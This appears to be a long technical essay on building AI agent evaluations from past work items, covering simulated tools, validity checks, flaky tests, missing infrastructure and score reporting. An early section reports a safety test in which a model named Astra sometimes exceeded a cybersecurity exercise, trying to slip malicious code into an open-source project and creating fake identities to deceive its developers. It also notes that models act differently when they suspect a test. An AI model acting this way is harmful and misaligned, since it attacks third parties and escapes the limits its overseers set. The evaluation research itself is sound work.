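Even so, runs that continue real conversations look far less like tests than conventional benchmarks do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify chat conversations and benchmark runs as real use or tests. It labeled about 5% of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs from each conventional benchmark. Two of these benchmarks, Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, were built from OpenAI's own past work. GPT-5.2 mostly reacted to the format, such as a request to write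 a file named `solution.py`. Restoring the code and tools is therefore not enough to make a past task look like real work if its instructions still read like an exam.

### Simulated environments from other groups

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also ran Astra with simulated tools. OpenAI's safety document summarises the results. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other language models wrote every tool response, and Astra could not reach any real system.

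Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Running this kind of experiment on live systems would be irresponsible, and someone writing a mock by hand could hardly foresee that Astra would create fake identities to deceive the project's developers.

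Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly recognized that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. In past security incidents, however, models from other developers wrongly concluded that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their instructions.

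Li, Inan and their co-authors use simulation for training. They consider purpose-built environments heavy and brittle because each one needs its own tools and rules. Their method, Simia, uses language models to write complete practice runs, including the tool responses, from a small set of examples. They tested it on τ²-Bench, a set of airline and shop customer-service tasks with working tools. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 23.8 points without extra training, 35.7 after training on the original examples alone, and 49.3 after training on the simulated runs.

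Agents can therefore learn skills from simulated tools that carry over to real ones. This is weaker evidence that simulated tools are suitable for testing, because training spreads over tens of thousands of runs and can tolerate many false responses, while a single false response can decide the result of a test task. In a further stage, Li and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini both simulate the tools and decide whether the agent had succeeded, which raised the average by another 1.7 points. A test that worked this way would be hard to trust, because if the model mistook a failed repair for a working one, it would both report a recovered job and award the point.

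### From misbehaviour rates to task success

Deployment simulation estimates how often a model misbehaves in one final turn, so a tool response only has to be plausible. For example, testing whether Astra takes a secret key without permission doesn't require a key that works. Errors in the simulation also matter less when two models face the same simulator, as Astra and Sol did, although the errors don't cancel if one model is more suspicious of the simulation than the other.

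Scoring task success requires much more than forecasting misbehaviour does, because the test has to cover the whole task, beginning with the ticket. If the test starts at the final turn of a Codex conversation, the earlier model and the employee may already have found the fault, and the new model may only have to write the last few lines. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts of misbehaviour, but such a forecast can be accurate even if the model never finishes the task.

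The responses would also have to be correct wherever they affect the result. Suppose 1% of responses contain an error serious enough to mislead the agent, and these errors are independent. A run with 100 tool calls then has a 37% chance of having no such errors, and a run with 200 calls has a 13% chance. A judge who compares whole runs for plausibility could miss nearly all of these errors.

Two of the simulator's aids could give away the solution. The original run contains the conclusion that the engineer or earlier agent reached, and a simulator that has read it may put the relevant line into a log that the new model opens for another reason. Read-only access to today's services lets the simulator see everything written since the original run, which may include the fix. These leaks matter little when researchers are only counting misbehaviour in recent conversations. For a year-old bug,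 the evaluator would have to limit the simulator to records from before the ticket arrived, and accept that it will invent more of its responses.

The most important condition is that the simulator does not determine whether the model succeeds. Bug-fixing tasks can meet this condition, because hidden tests can run on the real code in the container whatever the simulated chat or ticket system returned. A false response might make the model fail a task it could have solved, but it can't by itself make a wrong repair pass the tests. In the data-loader task, however, success means that 512 accelerators stop waiting for data. If a language model generates the read speeds after the repair, it has to predict whether the repair works, which is what the test was supposed to measure.

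An evaluator could test a simulator on work items recent enough that the real services still give the right answers. She would run the same models on each item with real and simulated services, under supervision, and compare the results task by task. She should include repairs she knows to be wrong, since a simulator that tends to report success would show the job recovering after those too.

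## Checking that the restored environment behaves like the original

After restoring or replacing each part of a work item, an evaluator still has to check the resulting task before testing a model on it. The task may be impossible, as some of OpenAI's diagnosis problems turned out to be, or it may award points to a model that did nothing.

### Five checks before accepting a task

She can find many of these faults with the reference solution, the tests and one colleague:

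1. She runs the chosen tests on the pre-change state. They must fail.
2. She applies the reference solution and runs the tests again. They must pass.
3. She runs tests of unrelated behaviour on both versions. They must pass both times.
4. She submits an empty answer, with no changes, to the program that will grade the models. It must score zero.
5. She gives a colleague who has not seen the fix exactly what the agent will get. The colleague must be able to solve the task.

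| Check | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-change state fails | The bug has not come back, for example because a newer library hides it | A test that fails for another reason, such as a missing package |
| Reference solution passes | A missing package or stricter compiler that makes the task impossible | A grading setup that accepts only the engineers' own solution |
| Unrelated tests pass | Damage to the rest of the project from a bad backout or an incomplete installation | Anything the tests do not cover, such as speed under load |
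| Empty answer scores zero | A faulty grading program, such as one that treats a run with no test results as a pass | Tests so weak that a wrong repair passes |
| A person can solve it | Missing files, or hidden tests that demand a function name the request never mentions | A leaked answer, which helps the person too |

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, ran the reference solution and an empty answer three times each on 120 tasks from *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a set of long programming tasks. On 113 tasks, the reference solution passed every time and the empty answer failed every time. Four of the other seven tasks came from one JavaScript project whose tests needed more than the 8 GB of memory available. On two more, the reference solution failed in every setup. On the last, it failed because the tests had to download packages and the containers had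 no network access.

A passing reference solution shows only that the environment works for that solution. Some evaluators cut off the network and store the packages that the reference solution needs. Ding and colleagues rebuilt such a store for 11 tasks in which the engineers had changed the version of a Go package. The reference solution passed on all 11, but six of 15 other solutions that the benchmark's official grading had accepted failed every run. All six passed once the researchers added the packages they used. On one task, three models had each chosen a version of a small library that the engineers had not chosen.

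The researchers picked these 11 tasks because they expected trouble, so 6 in 15 does not measure how common the problem is. In their main sample, none of the 59 accepted Go solutions failed when they simply switched off the network. If the solutions are independent, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as almost 5%. An evaluator can test for this fault by having colleagues or earlier models write a few correct solutions that differ from the engineers' own, then grading them.

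Whoever checks the restored environment should also submit answers known to be wrong. Ding and colleagues reran 112 solutions that the official grading had rejected, and nine passed every time, for reasons they did not establish. An empty answer would not have revealed the discrepancy, because it fails even a weak test.

A diagnosis task has no tests, but its grader can be checked in a similar way. The engineer's own explanation should get full marks, and an empty answer should get none. The most useful third answer to try is a fluent one that misses the cause. For the slow data loader, it could say that the storage service was overloaded, which is true but only restates the symptom. If the grader gives that answer credit, models can earn points by paraphrasing the ticket.

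Having a person solve every task takes a lot of time, since a bug that took one engineer two days may take another just as long, so benchmark builders look for quicker checks. For SWE-Bench Pro, people read each fail-to-pass test and removed those that were irrelevant to the task description or too broad. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) had 82 screened annotators inspect the tasks that the strongest models failed. This concentrates the work where unfair tasks are likely, but it biases the result, because removing tasks that every model failed raises every score, while tasks that models can pass without properly solving them stay in. The evaluator should therefore inspect some solved tasks as well. Confirming from a successful run that the model solved the task honestly also proves that the task is solvable, without a person having to solve it.

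### Tests that fail at random

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. Suppose 1,000 tests unrelated to the change each fail at random 5% of the time. If the evaluator runs them once on the pre-change state, about 50 will fail. Nearly all of those will pass when she runs them with the reference solution, so they will look like fail-to-pass tests. If she requires three failures in a row on the pre-change state and the failures are independent, the expected number that fail all three times is 1,000 × 0.05³ = 0.125.

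If a task's only fail-to-pass test is false, the task is too easy, because a model that changes nothing will pass 95% of the time. Running an empty answer once will usually expose the problem, and running it several times almost always will.

Random failures also make models fail tasks they have solved. If a task requires 1,000 older tests to keep passing, and each test run has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at random, a correct solution passes them all with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Rerunning each failed test once, and counting it as failed only if it fails again, raises this to 99.9%.

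A few clean runs do not rule out rare failures. A test that fails 1% of the time passes three runs in a row 97% of the time, and an evaluator would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) used 10,000 runs and still warns that they do not guarantee finding every rare flaky test. A test that fails on average once in 10,000 runs would have a 37% chance of passing all of them.

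Whether a test is flaky can also depend on the machine. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) took 137 tests that earlier work had found to be flaky and ran most of them 100 times on a new machine. Only 45.3% were flaky there. The reverse can happen too, so tests that were stable for a year can start to fail if the company moves its test environments to different machines.

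### Failures that happen together

The figure of 0.125 assumes that failures are independent, but in a shared build system they often are not. When the network or a package server goes down, many tests fail at once. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 Java projects whose test suites other researchers had run 10,000 times each, and grouped the flaky tests that tended to fail in the same runs. Of the 810 flaky tests, 75% belonged to such a group, and the average group had 13.5 tests. The main causes were network trouble and unstable external dependencies. Tests also fail together in commercial software. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) analyses 127 issue reports from SAP's HANA database that each link several tests.

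Parry and colleagues measured failures within one run. The three-failure rule is also weaker when the cause of a failure lasts from one run to the next. Suppose outages lasting for hours account for one percentage point of the 5% failure rate, and the remaining failures are independent. Three runs within ten minutes of each other will then wrongly admit about ten tests out of 1,000, some 80 times as many as if all failures were independent.

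REAP counts only the third run because start-up failures spoil the first two, which is a different kind of dependence. This rule is therefore quite different from requiring three failures, although both take three runs.

| Rule for the pre-change state | False tests admitted from 1,000, if failures are independent | Start-up failures that end after two runs | An outage during all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
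| One run must fail | 50 | Admits them | Admits them |
| All three runs must fail | 0.125 | Rejects them | Admits them |
| Only the third run counts | 50 | Rejects them | Admits them, unless another filter catches them |

Jha and colleagues add two such filters. They discard a test if its last log matches a known infrastructure error, and they use a language model to remove irrelevant tests before any test runs. If the model cuts 1,000 irrelevant tests to 60, the third run admits about three of them. People checked 25 pairs of changes and tests that the model had marked as relevant, and judged three irrelevant.

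An evaluator can combine the rules by discarding two warm-up runs and then requiring three failures on different machines and days. She should alternate these runs with runs of the reference solution, so that an outage makes the reference solution fail too and the test does not qualify.

Running the reference solution also catches failures that repeated test runs alone cannot. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) identified 28 tests whose results change with the operating system, the browser or the version of Node.js. In the wrong environment, such a test may fail every time, with or without the fix. REAP does not rerun tests with the fix in place, so it could admit a test that always fails on the evaluation machines, and no model could solve that task.

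Requiring three failures works poorly when the original bug was intermittent. If two processes collide in 70% of runs, the right test fails three times in a row only 34% of the time, so the evaluator will probably discard a real task. It is better for the test to repeat the operation many times and fail if any attempt goes wrong. With ten attempts, the test fails on the old code more than 99.9% of the time.

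### Replaying the original commands

Tests check only the behavior they were written to check. If the original work left a trace (a recording of each command and its output), the evaluator can rerun the commands in the restored environment and compare the outputs.

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) does this for sessions between users and coding agents. There is no snapshot of the user's files, so the method first rebuilds the files and installed software from the trace. Language models restore the file contents that the trace shows, write plausible contents for the missing parts and download public datasets. The order of events helps to separate the starting state from later changes. For example, a package that the agent used before any command installed it was there at the start, while the rebuilt environment must start without a package that a command installed halfway through.

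The method then runs the original commands in order in a fresh container. For each command *t*, a language model compares the new output with the recorded one and gives a mark *m* between 0 and 1, where 1 means identical. The replay score is the average over the *n* commands it could mark:

replay score = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ) / *n*

Low scores show where the restored environment differs from the original. Other models repair those parts and replay the whole trace, typically for at most three rounds. A person then checks the result.

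Shi and colleagues tested the method on 143 sessions. They excluded ten that needed unsupported platforms or hardware, and could not complete one other. The remaining 132 had an average replay score of 0.9175, and 119 of them scored at least 0.8. Among sessions scored both before and after the repairs, the average rose from 0.8192 to 0.9175. In a separate check of the rebuilt files, people accepted 38 of 46 workspaces (82.6%). One of 41 workspaces contained a leaked file, which the original agent had created as part of its solution.

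A high average replay score can hide a failure to reproduce the bug. If 49 of a trace's 50 commands give identical results, the score is 0.98 even if the remaining command is the one that showed the bug. In the data-loader example, the engineer's file listings and code searches would replay perfectly, but her measurement of read times would no longer show the slowdown. An evaluator should therefore identify the commands that revealed the problem and require each of them to match. For timings, the evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference to accept.

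More repair did not always help. The researchers compared full recovery with a simpler version that only fixed start-up errors:

| Sessions, grouped by their score in the simpler version | Simpler version | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (below 0.70) | 0.530 | 0.821 |
| Medium (0.70 to below 0.95) | 0.846 | 0.917 |
| Easy (0.95 or more) | 0.987 | 0.932 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that further repair can make a good environment worse. That may be true, but they grouped the sessions by first score. Sessions that landed in the easy group partly by luck would tend to score lower the second time regardless of repair, and those in the hard group would tend to score higher. The samples were also small, with 29 sessions in the simpler version and 26 in the full one. It is sensible to keep the earlier copy of an environment and return to it if a repair lowers the score.

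The replay score measures something different from the win rate that OpenAI used for simulated tools, since a realistic response can still contain the wrong number. But the replay score tests only the commands in the trace, and a new model will run others. It can also overstate how well the environment was restored, because the repairs target the same commands that produce the score. To avoid this, the evaluator could hold back a fifth of the read-only commands, such as searches and listings, hide their recorded outputs during the rebuild, and score the environment on those commands alone.

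Most of the sessions behind this method involve ordinary software on one machine. Shi and colleagues exclude tasks that depend on private services or internal platforms they cannot reproduce, and some of their packages lacked core files even after people had checked them. A company that still has the original commit and container image doesn't need to rebuild files from a trace, but it can still use the replay to test what it restored.

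### Files that nobody opened

*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns recorded agent sessions into environments for training new agents. A program collects the earliest visible version of each file that the agent read or changed, and leaves out files that the agent created. The recordings contain no direct evidence of files the agent never opened, system libraries that worked without being mentioned, or network resources.

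Collecting the visible files gave an average of 2.9 files for sessions of general command-line work. A second agent then added what seemed to be missing, which raised the average to 22.4. A language model judged whether each workspace gave a capable agent enough to attempt the task:

| Source of the sessions | Workspaces judged | Enough context before the additions | Enough context after |
|---|---|---|---|
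| Command-line work | 38,294 | 40.2% | 93.5% |
| Software repositories | 1,900 | 20.1% | 77.1% |

The judge checked whether the files were present and consistent, not whether the project builds. The researchers also read 30 of the completed command-line workspaces. None contained a solution, but eight had substantial files or code that the task did not need.

Some invented content is acceptable in training data. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on new solutions produced in these environments, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose by 11.9 points. Invented files are more of a problem when testing an agent on past work. If the original agent fixed the data loader without opening the storage library's retry settings, the rebuilt workspace would contain a plausible settings file that another model had written. A new agent that looked there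 first, as a careful engineer might, would be investigating invented settings.

The files that survive are also not a random sample. An agent that solved the task had opened the right files, so the next agent gets a small folder that is certain to contain the faulty one. Combining several sessions that used the same project helps with both problems, because each session shows different files. Wu and colleagues report that this produces more complex environments than any single session can.

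### Rechecking stored tasks

A task that passed every check in January can fail in June even though nobody has edited it. Its container runs on whatever kernel the host currently has, its certificates expire, and somebody may have updated the grading program.

Ding and colleagues measured such drift on stored results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. They regraded 1,929 saved solutions six times each, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. In 23 cases (1.2%), all six new verdicts differed from the stored verdict. Seven of these differences disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the container images changed the majority verdict in 16 cases (0.8%).

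None of this changed which version of the agent came first, but that version had solved 100 tasks to the runner-up's 87. On a test with 41 tasks, changed verdicts could alter the ranking more easily, because each one moves the score by 2.4 percentage points.

The evaluator should rerun the reference solution and an empty answer before evaluating each new model, and whenever somebody changes the machines, images or grading program. Rerunning saved solutions from earlier models as well, both right and wrong, makes the check more sensitive. These checks take little container time compared with the models' own runs. The main experiment by Ding and colleagues took 94 hours of container time for 5,997 runs, or just under a minute each. At that rate, six runs on each of 100 similar tasks would take about nine and a half hours.

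One failure is a poor reason to drop a task. If each task's reference solution fails at random in 1% of runs, and an evaluator runs it three times a month on each of 100 tasks, about three runs will fail every month. Retiring every task that fails once would remove about 30 of the 100 within a year. The evaluator should instead repeat the failed run on the same machine and on another one. If it fails again on the first machine but passes on the second, the first machine is the cause.

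If the reference solution keeps failing everywhere, she can sometimes repair the environment without changing the problem, for example by setting the container's clock to a time before a certificate expired. The repaired task is a new version, so she has to repeat all five checks. She should retire the task if the only available repair would change what the model has to do, or if the necessary hardware or service no longer exists. A leaked solution is also a reason to retire it. Meta avoids many of these decisions by periodically replacing old tasks with recent ones.

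Retiring a task changes scores even if the models stay the same. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of 41 bugs, or 78.05%. If OpenAI retired two of the bugs it failed, its score would rise to 82.05%. An evaluator who retires a task therefore has to recalculate every earlier model's score on the remaining tasks and check whether the threshold still means the same thing on the smaller set.

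## How missing infrastructure changes the difficulty of a task

A restored task can pass every check and still be harder or easier than the work the engineer did. It is harder if the model lacks a log that the engineer opened in the first minute, and easier if someone has already picked out the five files that matter. Many restored tasks are harder in some ways and easier in others. The evaluator also has to drop some work items, which changes the average difficulty of the set.

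### Missing records, tools and experiments

OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the withdrawn set of 20 diagnosis problems, contained some that no model could have solved under test conditions. OpenAI does not say how many or why. Its researchers had presumably diagnosed these problems when they first arose, so either the test environment lacked something they had used or the grading rejected good answers.

A few unsolvable problems can distort such a test considerably. Suppose 6 of the 20 were unsolvable. A model that solved all the others would score 70%, and the developer would conclude that it still had much to learn. If the company had set a safety threshold at 75%, no model could cross it. Unsolvable problems also shrink the differences between models' scores. A model that solved half of the solvable problems would score 35%, which is 35 points below the model that solved them all, instead of 50.

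Faulty tasks seem to hide the ability of strong models more than that of weak ones. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that people and language models had reviewed before release, and found that 28 needed repair. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. Changes to outside packages or websites had affected 12, and eight had problems with their environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault.

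The researchers then ran 19 agents on the original and the repaired tasks. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, and rankings by up to three places. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained over seven points more than the overall trend predicted, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before. Buchanan and colleagues note that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so a weak agent fails them whether or not the tasks are broken. Most of the change came from five tasks whose tests had rejected valid solutions, so this is better evidence about faulty grading than about missing infrastructure. But an unsolvable environment should also hurt strong agents more, because it only lowers the scores of models that would otherwise have succeeded.

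Missing tools usually make a task harder without making it impossible. Jha and colleagues compared two agent programs on Harvest, Meta's set of 132 tasks from developers' requests. The better-equipped program has about three times as many tools, including code navigation, local diagnostics and a search of the company's internal knowledge. It solved more tasks than the basic program in every configuration. The two programs also have different instructions, so the tools may not explain the whole difference, but the records of tool calls suggest that they explain some of it. With Claude Opus 4.6, 68% of the basic program's calls read or searched files, compared with 40% for the better-equipped one.

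The agent also received context files, in which Meta's developers explain coding conventions, the build system and other internal knowledge. These raised the basic program's solve rate by 6.4 percentage points, or about eight tasks. Some of the gain came from commands that the agent used only when it had the files, such as a test runner for one part of the code. Four sessions ran out of steps, down from seven without the files, but runs took about 32% longer. The better-equipped program gained nothing from the files and sometimes did slightly worse, probably because its tools already supplied the same information.

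The effect of losing one resource depends on which others remain. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether old documentation is worth restoring. She deletes it from a fully equipped environment, sees no change in the score, and leaves it out. If the final environment also lacks code search, the absence of documentation could lower the score by several points. She should run the comparison in the environment that the models will use.

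A missing tool can also affect some models more than others. On Harvest, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the command line for 56% of its tool calls, while GPT-5.4 used search most, for 37%. Their scores differed by about one point or less. If an evaluator restored the command line but not the search service, GPT-5.4's score would probably drop more, at least until it switched to searching from the command line. A company could then choose the wrong model because its test environment lacked a tool.

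The loss is different when a model can't run experiments, because it can't rule out wrong ideas. Suppose the records leave three possible causes for a slow job, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A model that has to answer immediately picks the first and is right half the time. If it can reliably test the first cause, it switches to the second if the test rules out the first, so it is right 80% of the time. With two such tests it is always right.

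OpenAI has added leaderboard feedback to one of its public tests, MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 Kaggle-style machine-learning problems. An agent can submit up to three solutions and see how they score on the test data. Kaggle competitors usually see results on only part of the test data, and the rest decides the final ranking. If agents see results on the same data that decides their score, they learn more from each submission than the human competitors did.

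### Limits on memory and time

An evaluator can restore every file and still change a task's difficulty by giving the container too little or too much memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processor limits. In the strictest setting, each container got exactly the resources that the task's author had specified, and the system killed it if it used more. The most generous setting had no limit.

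| Resources | Runs that failed because of the infrastructure | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | No measurable change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving containers up to three times the specified resources prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost four because the model could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one task, which requires fitting a Bayesian network, some models start by installing several large data-science packages and run out of memory in a small container before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library and succeed whether the memory limit is tight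 or generous.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. With five times the memory, the score rose by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction for several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

Anthropic recommends giving each task two memory settings: an amount the container always gets, and a higher limit at which the system stops it. The evaluator should choose them so that scores at the two amounts don't differ measurably. This works for a public benchmark, where the designers decide how much memory a task should allow. For a past work item, the evaluator can also look up how much memory the engineer's machine had. If the engineer had 128 GB and the container stops at 8 GB, the model's task is harder than the engineer's was, and if the sizes are reversed, it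 is easier.

Time limits can matter even more. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of all failed runs on the repaired Terminal-Bench timed out. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex program than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple agent program. Most of that gap closed when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, so it was mostly a difference in speed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five.

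Anthropic has noticed, but not formally measured, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. Slower responses can make a model fail a task that has a strict time limit.

The right time limit depends on what the company wants to know. A model that needs 30 hours to fix a small bug may be useless to a product team. A safety team wants to know whether the model can do the work at all, and a slow model can become fast when its developer buys more hardware. A safety team should therefore use a limit that the strongest models rarely reach. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has given every task eight hours, and frontier models now rarely or never run out of time.

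### Work that the evaluator has already done

Most coding tests give the model a container with everything installed. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tests the setup work that this removes. Its 93 tasks start from a bare Linux machine, on which an agent has to install packages, resolve version conflicts, and start databases and other services. OpenHands, a coding agent, set up between 38.9% and 57.4% of the repositories and between 20.0% and 53.3% of the local databases. Between 38% and 89% of its actions were unnecessary compared with a skilled person's. It also sometimes followed invented requirements or made changes that did not persist for later users of the machine.

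Other results from that year were lower. The best method in *EnvBench* (2025) set up 29.47% of 665 projects for the Java platform and 6.69% of 329 Python projects, but these figures are not directly comparable with Arora and colleagues' because the success criteria differ. Li and colleagues' 2026 tests of the setup program HerAgent showed that agents have since improved. Kuang, Li and colleagues still call setup a bottleneck in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2026).

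By a rough calculation, a prepared container could raise an agent's score from about 34% to 60%. This assumes that the agent can set up 57% of projects from a bare machine, and that setup failures and task failures are independent. In practice, messy projects are probably hard both to install and to repair, so the failures would overlap and the bare-machine score would be somewhat higher than 34%.

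The engineer who did the original work usually had a working machine before the ticket arrived, so a prepared container doesn't necessarily make the task easier than it was for her, and starting a model from a bare machine would add work she never did. The container does make the task easier when setup was part of the original work. For example, if the ticket says that a training job crashes after a driver update, whoever built the container had to find a driver and a version of PyTorch that work together, and may have solved the ticket in the process.

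*CORE-Bench* (2024) is useful here because it varies how much the evaluator supplies. Agents have to reproduce the results of published research papers from their code, at three levels:

1. At the easy level, the environment already contains the output of the paper's code, and the agent only has to find the relevant results.
2. At the medium level, the agent gets a Docker command that reruns the code.
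3. At the hard level, the agent has to install the dependencies and work out the right command itself.

CORE-Agent with the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 44.44%, 32.59% and 16.30% on the three levels. That model is long outdated, and a current one would probably lose much less between levels, but the three-level design is still worth copying. For the data-loader task, an evaluator could make one version with exported charts that show the slowdown, a second with a command that restarts the slow job, and a third with only the repository, the full set of metrics and a way to launch jobs. If a model solves only the first version, its success depended mostly on the evaluator's preparation.

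Isolating the relevant files has a similar effect. The basic program's 68% share of reading and searching comes from work in a repository that holds most of Meta's code. If an evaluator copies only the data loader's folder into a container, the model can read all of it in a few minutes and avoids the search that took much of the engineer's time. Copying the storage library, the job launcher and a few unrelated projects as well would restore part of the search and take little extra work.

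Removing the waiting makes a task shorter, so the time the engineer took no longer shows how long the model has to work. Suppose the engineer ran four test jobs, each of which waited three hours in the queue and ran for one hour. Those jobs took 16 hours in total. If the model gets the stored results immediately, the same bug may take only three or four hours of work. OpenAI's 41 research bugs took hours or days, but OpenAI does not separate thinking from waiting in those times, so GPT-6 Astra's score on them is weak evidence that the model can work productively for days.

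### Work items that nobody can restore

Evaluators drop work items whose environments they can't rebuild. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) presents RepoFactory, a program that turned public projects into 10,159 environments in which an agent rebuilds a whole project from a description. RepoFactory excludes projects that need outside services, internet access, a graphical interface or special hardware, and projects with 40,000 or more lines of Python. It keeps network programs if their tests use only mocks or local connections. Every test must pass in a fresh container without internet access.

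These rules make sense for training, where an agent needs thousands of attempts that each use few resources and give reliable feedback. If an AI company applied them to its own work items, it would exclude nearly every item that involves a training cluster.

Many items are also lost because nobody can find the right package versions. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) describes SetupAgent, a program that looks for the environment a project had at the time of a past change. It succeeded for 44 of 154 repositories in one set. Across the experiments, it recovered 20% to 30% of repositories when it started without known commands, and 55% to 75% of the past changes in those repositories. If every repository held the same number of changes, it would have recovered 11% to 23% of all changes.

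There is some evidence that the lost items are harder than average. RepoFactory sorted its environments into five equal groups by a measure that combines the amount of code with the number of packages a project needs. Qwen3.8-Max fully succeeded in 23.0% of its attempts in the lowest group and 13.4% in the highest. If this trend continues above the limit of 40,000 lines, the excluded projects are harder still. But these results are for work on whole projects, and a single work item can need a cluster and still be easy. For example, a job may have failed only because somebody requested too little memory, and dropping easy items like this lowers a score.

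When a project fails RepoFactory's validity checks, a language model may revise its code, task description and tests until the project passes. This saves projects that would otherwise be lost, and is harmless in training. But in a test built from past work, the revised task would no longer be the one the engineer completed, so the evaluator should count it as lost.

Evaluations built from past work also leave out tasks that people failed to complete. REAP keeps only changes that reached Meta's main line, so Harvest contains no requests that developers gave up on. A model might solve some of them, but a company cannot find out by testing it only on finished work.

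### An example with 100 work items

Suppose a company selects 100 past work items at random. Twenty of them need a training cluster, so the evaluator drops them. Eight of the remaining 80 lack a log that the original engineer needed, and nobody notices. The agent fails all eight and solves 36 of the other 72.

| Method of counting | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks that the agent attempted | 36 of 80 | 45% |
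| Without the eight that lack a log | 36 of 72 | 50% |
| All 100 items, with the same access that the engineers had | (36 + 2 + 4) of 100 | 42% |

The last row assumes that with full access the agent would solve 2 of the 20 cluster items and 4 of the 8 items with a missing log. The company needs this figure to answer its question, but would never see it.

The reported 45% is closer to the true figure than 50% is, but only because two errors happen to partly cancel. The missing logs lower the score, and the dropped cluster items raise it. Removing the eight tasks with missing logs would raise the reported score to 50%, further from the true figure. Recovering the logs would also give 50%, because the agent would then solve 40 of 80 tasks. The remaining gap of eight points comes entirely from the 20 dropped cluster items.

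The gap matters if the company has a threshold. If the threshold is 48%, the agent scores below it in the first report and above it after the evaluator corrects the tasks, although the agent hasn't changed and its true score is 42%.

Missing items can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a second agent solves 34 of the 72 sound tasks, so the report gives it 42.5%. With full access it would also solve 7 of the 20 cluster items and 5 of the 8 with missing logs, for a total of 46%. It is the better engineer, but it ranks second because its strengths lie in work the test leaves out.

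The evaluator can calculate how far off the 45% could be without knowing any of these hidden numbers. The agent's true score is between 36%, if it would fail all 28 missing or broken items, and 64%, if it would solve them all. Adding more work items of the same kind would reduce the random error in the score but would not narrow this range, because the same share of the new items would be missing or broken.

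To narrow the range, the evaluator can restore a few of the dropped items at full cost. Suppose she picks five of the 20 cluster items at random and the agent solves none of them. If it could solve nine or more of the 20, it would fail all five at most about 3% of the time. She can therefore be fairly confident that it would solve no more than eight, which lowers the upper end of the range from 64% to 52%. At 320 accelerator-hours per attempt and $2 an hour, as in the cheaper cost estimate for the data loader, one attempt at each of the five items costs about $3,200. Random selection matters because the evaluator will be tempted to restore the five items that are easiest to set up, and those may also be the easiest to solve.

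The lost logs, however, cannot be recovered at any price. The evaluator could ask engineers who know the systems to attempt the eight tasks without the logs, and keep any task they solve in the test. She can't judge the agent's ability from its failure on the others.

### What to report with a score

A reader can judge a score on past work only if the evaluator also publishes what happened to the work items and how the test environment differed from the engineers' own. The table lists the most useful facts to publish, filled in for the example. Its resource figures are also invented.

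| What to report | In the example | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The number of items at the start, and how many the evaluator dropped at each step and why | 100 items; 20 dropped because they need a cluster | What kind of work the score leaves out |
| Tasks that no person or model has solved in the restored environment | Includes the eight without a log | How much lower than 100% the highest possible score may be; here it is 90% |
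| The range of the true score if the agent would fail or solve every missing or broken item | 36% to 64% | Whether a threshold lies inside the range |
| Tools and records that the engineers had and the agent lacked | Training cluster, eight logs, live dashboard | Why the tasks may be harder than they were |
| Help that the engineers did not have | Exported charts, stored results of test jobs | Why the tasks may be easier than they were |
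| Memory guarantee, memory limit and time limit, and the share of runs that each limit ended | 16 GB, 48 GB, 8 hours; 2% and 5% of runs | Whether the score partly measures speed or thrift |
| The version of the task set | 2.1.0 | Which earlier scores are comparable |

Terminal-Bench sensibly changes the first part of its version number when agents have to run again, for instance because a task has new instructions or more memory. The second part changes when only the grading is different, so the evaluator can regrade the saved results. The third is for changes that leave old scores valid, such as better documentation.

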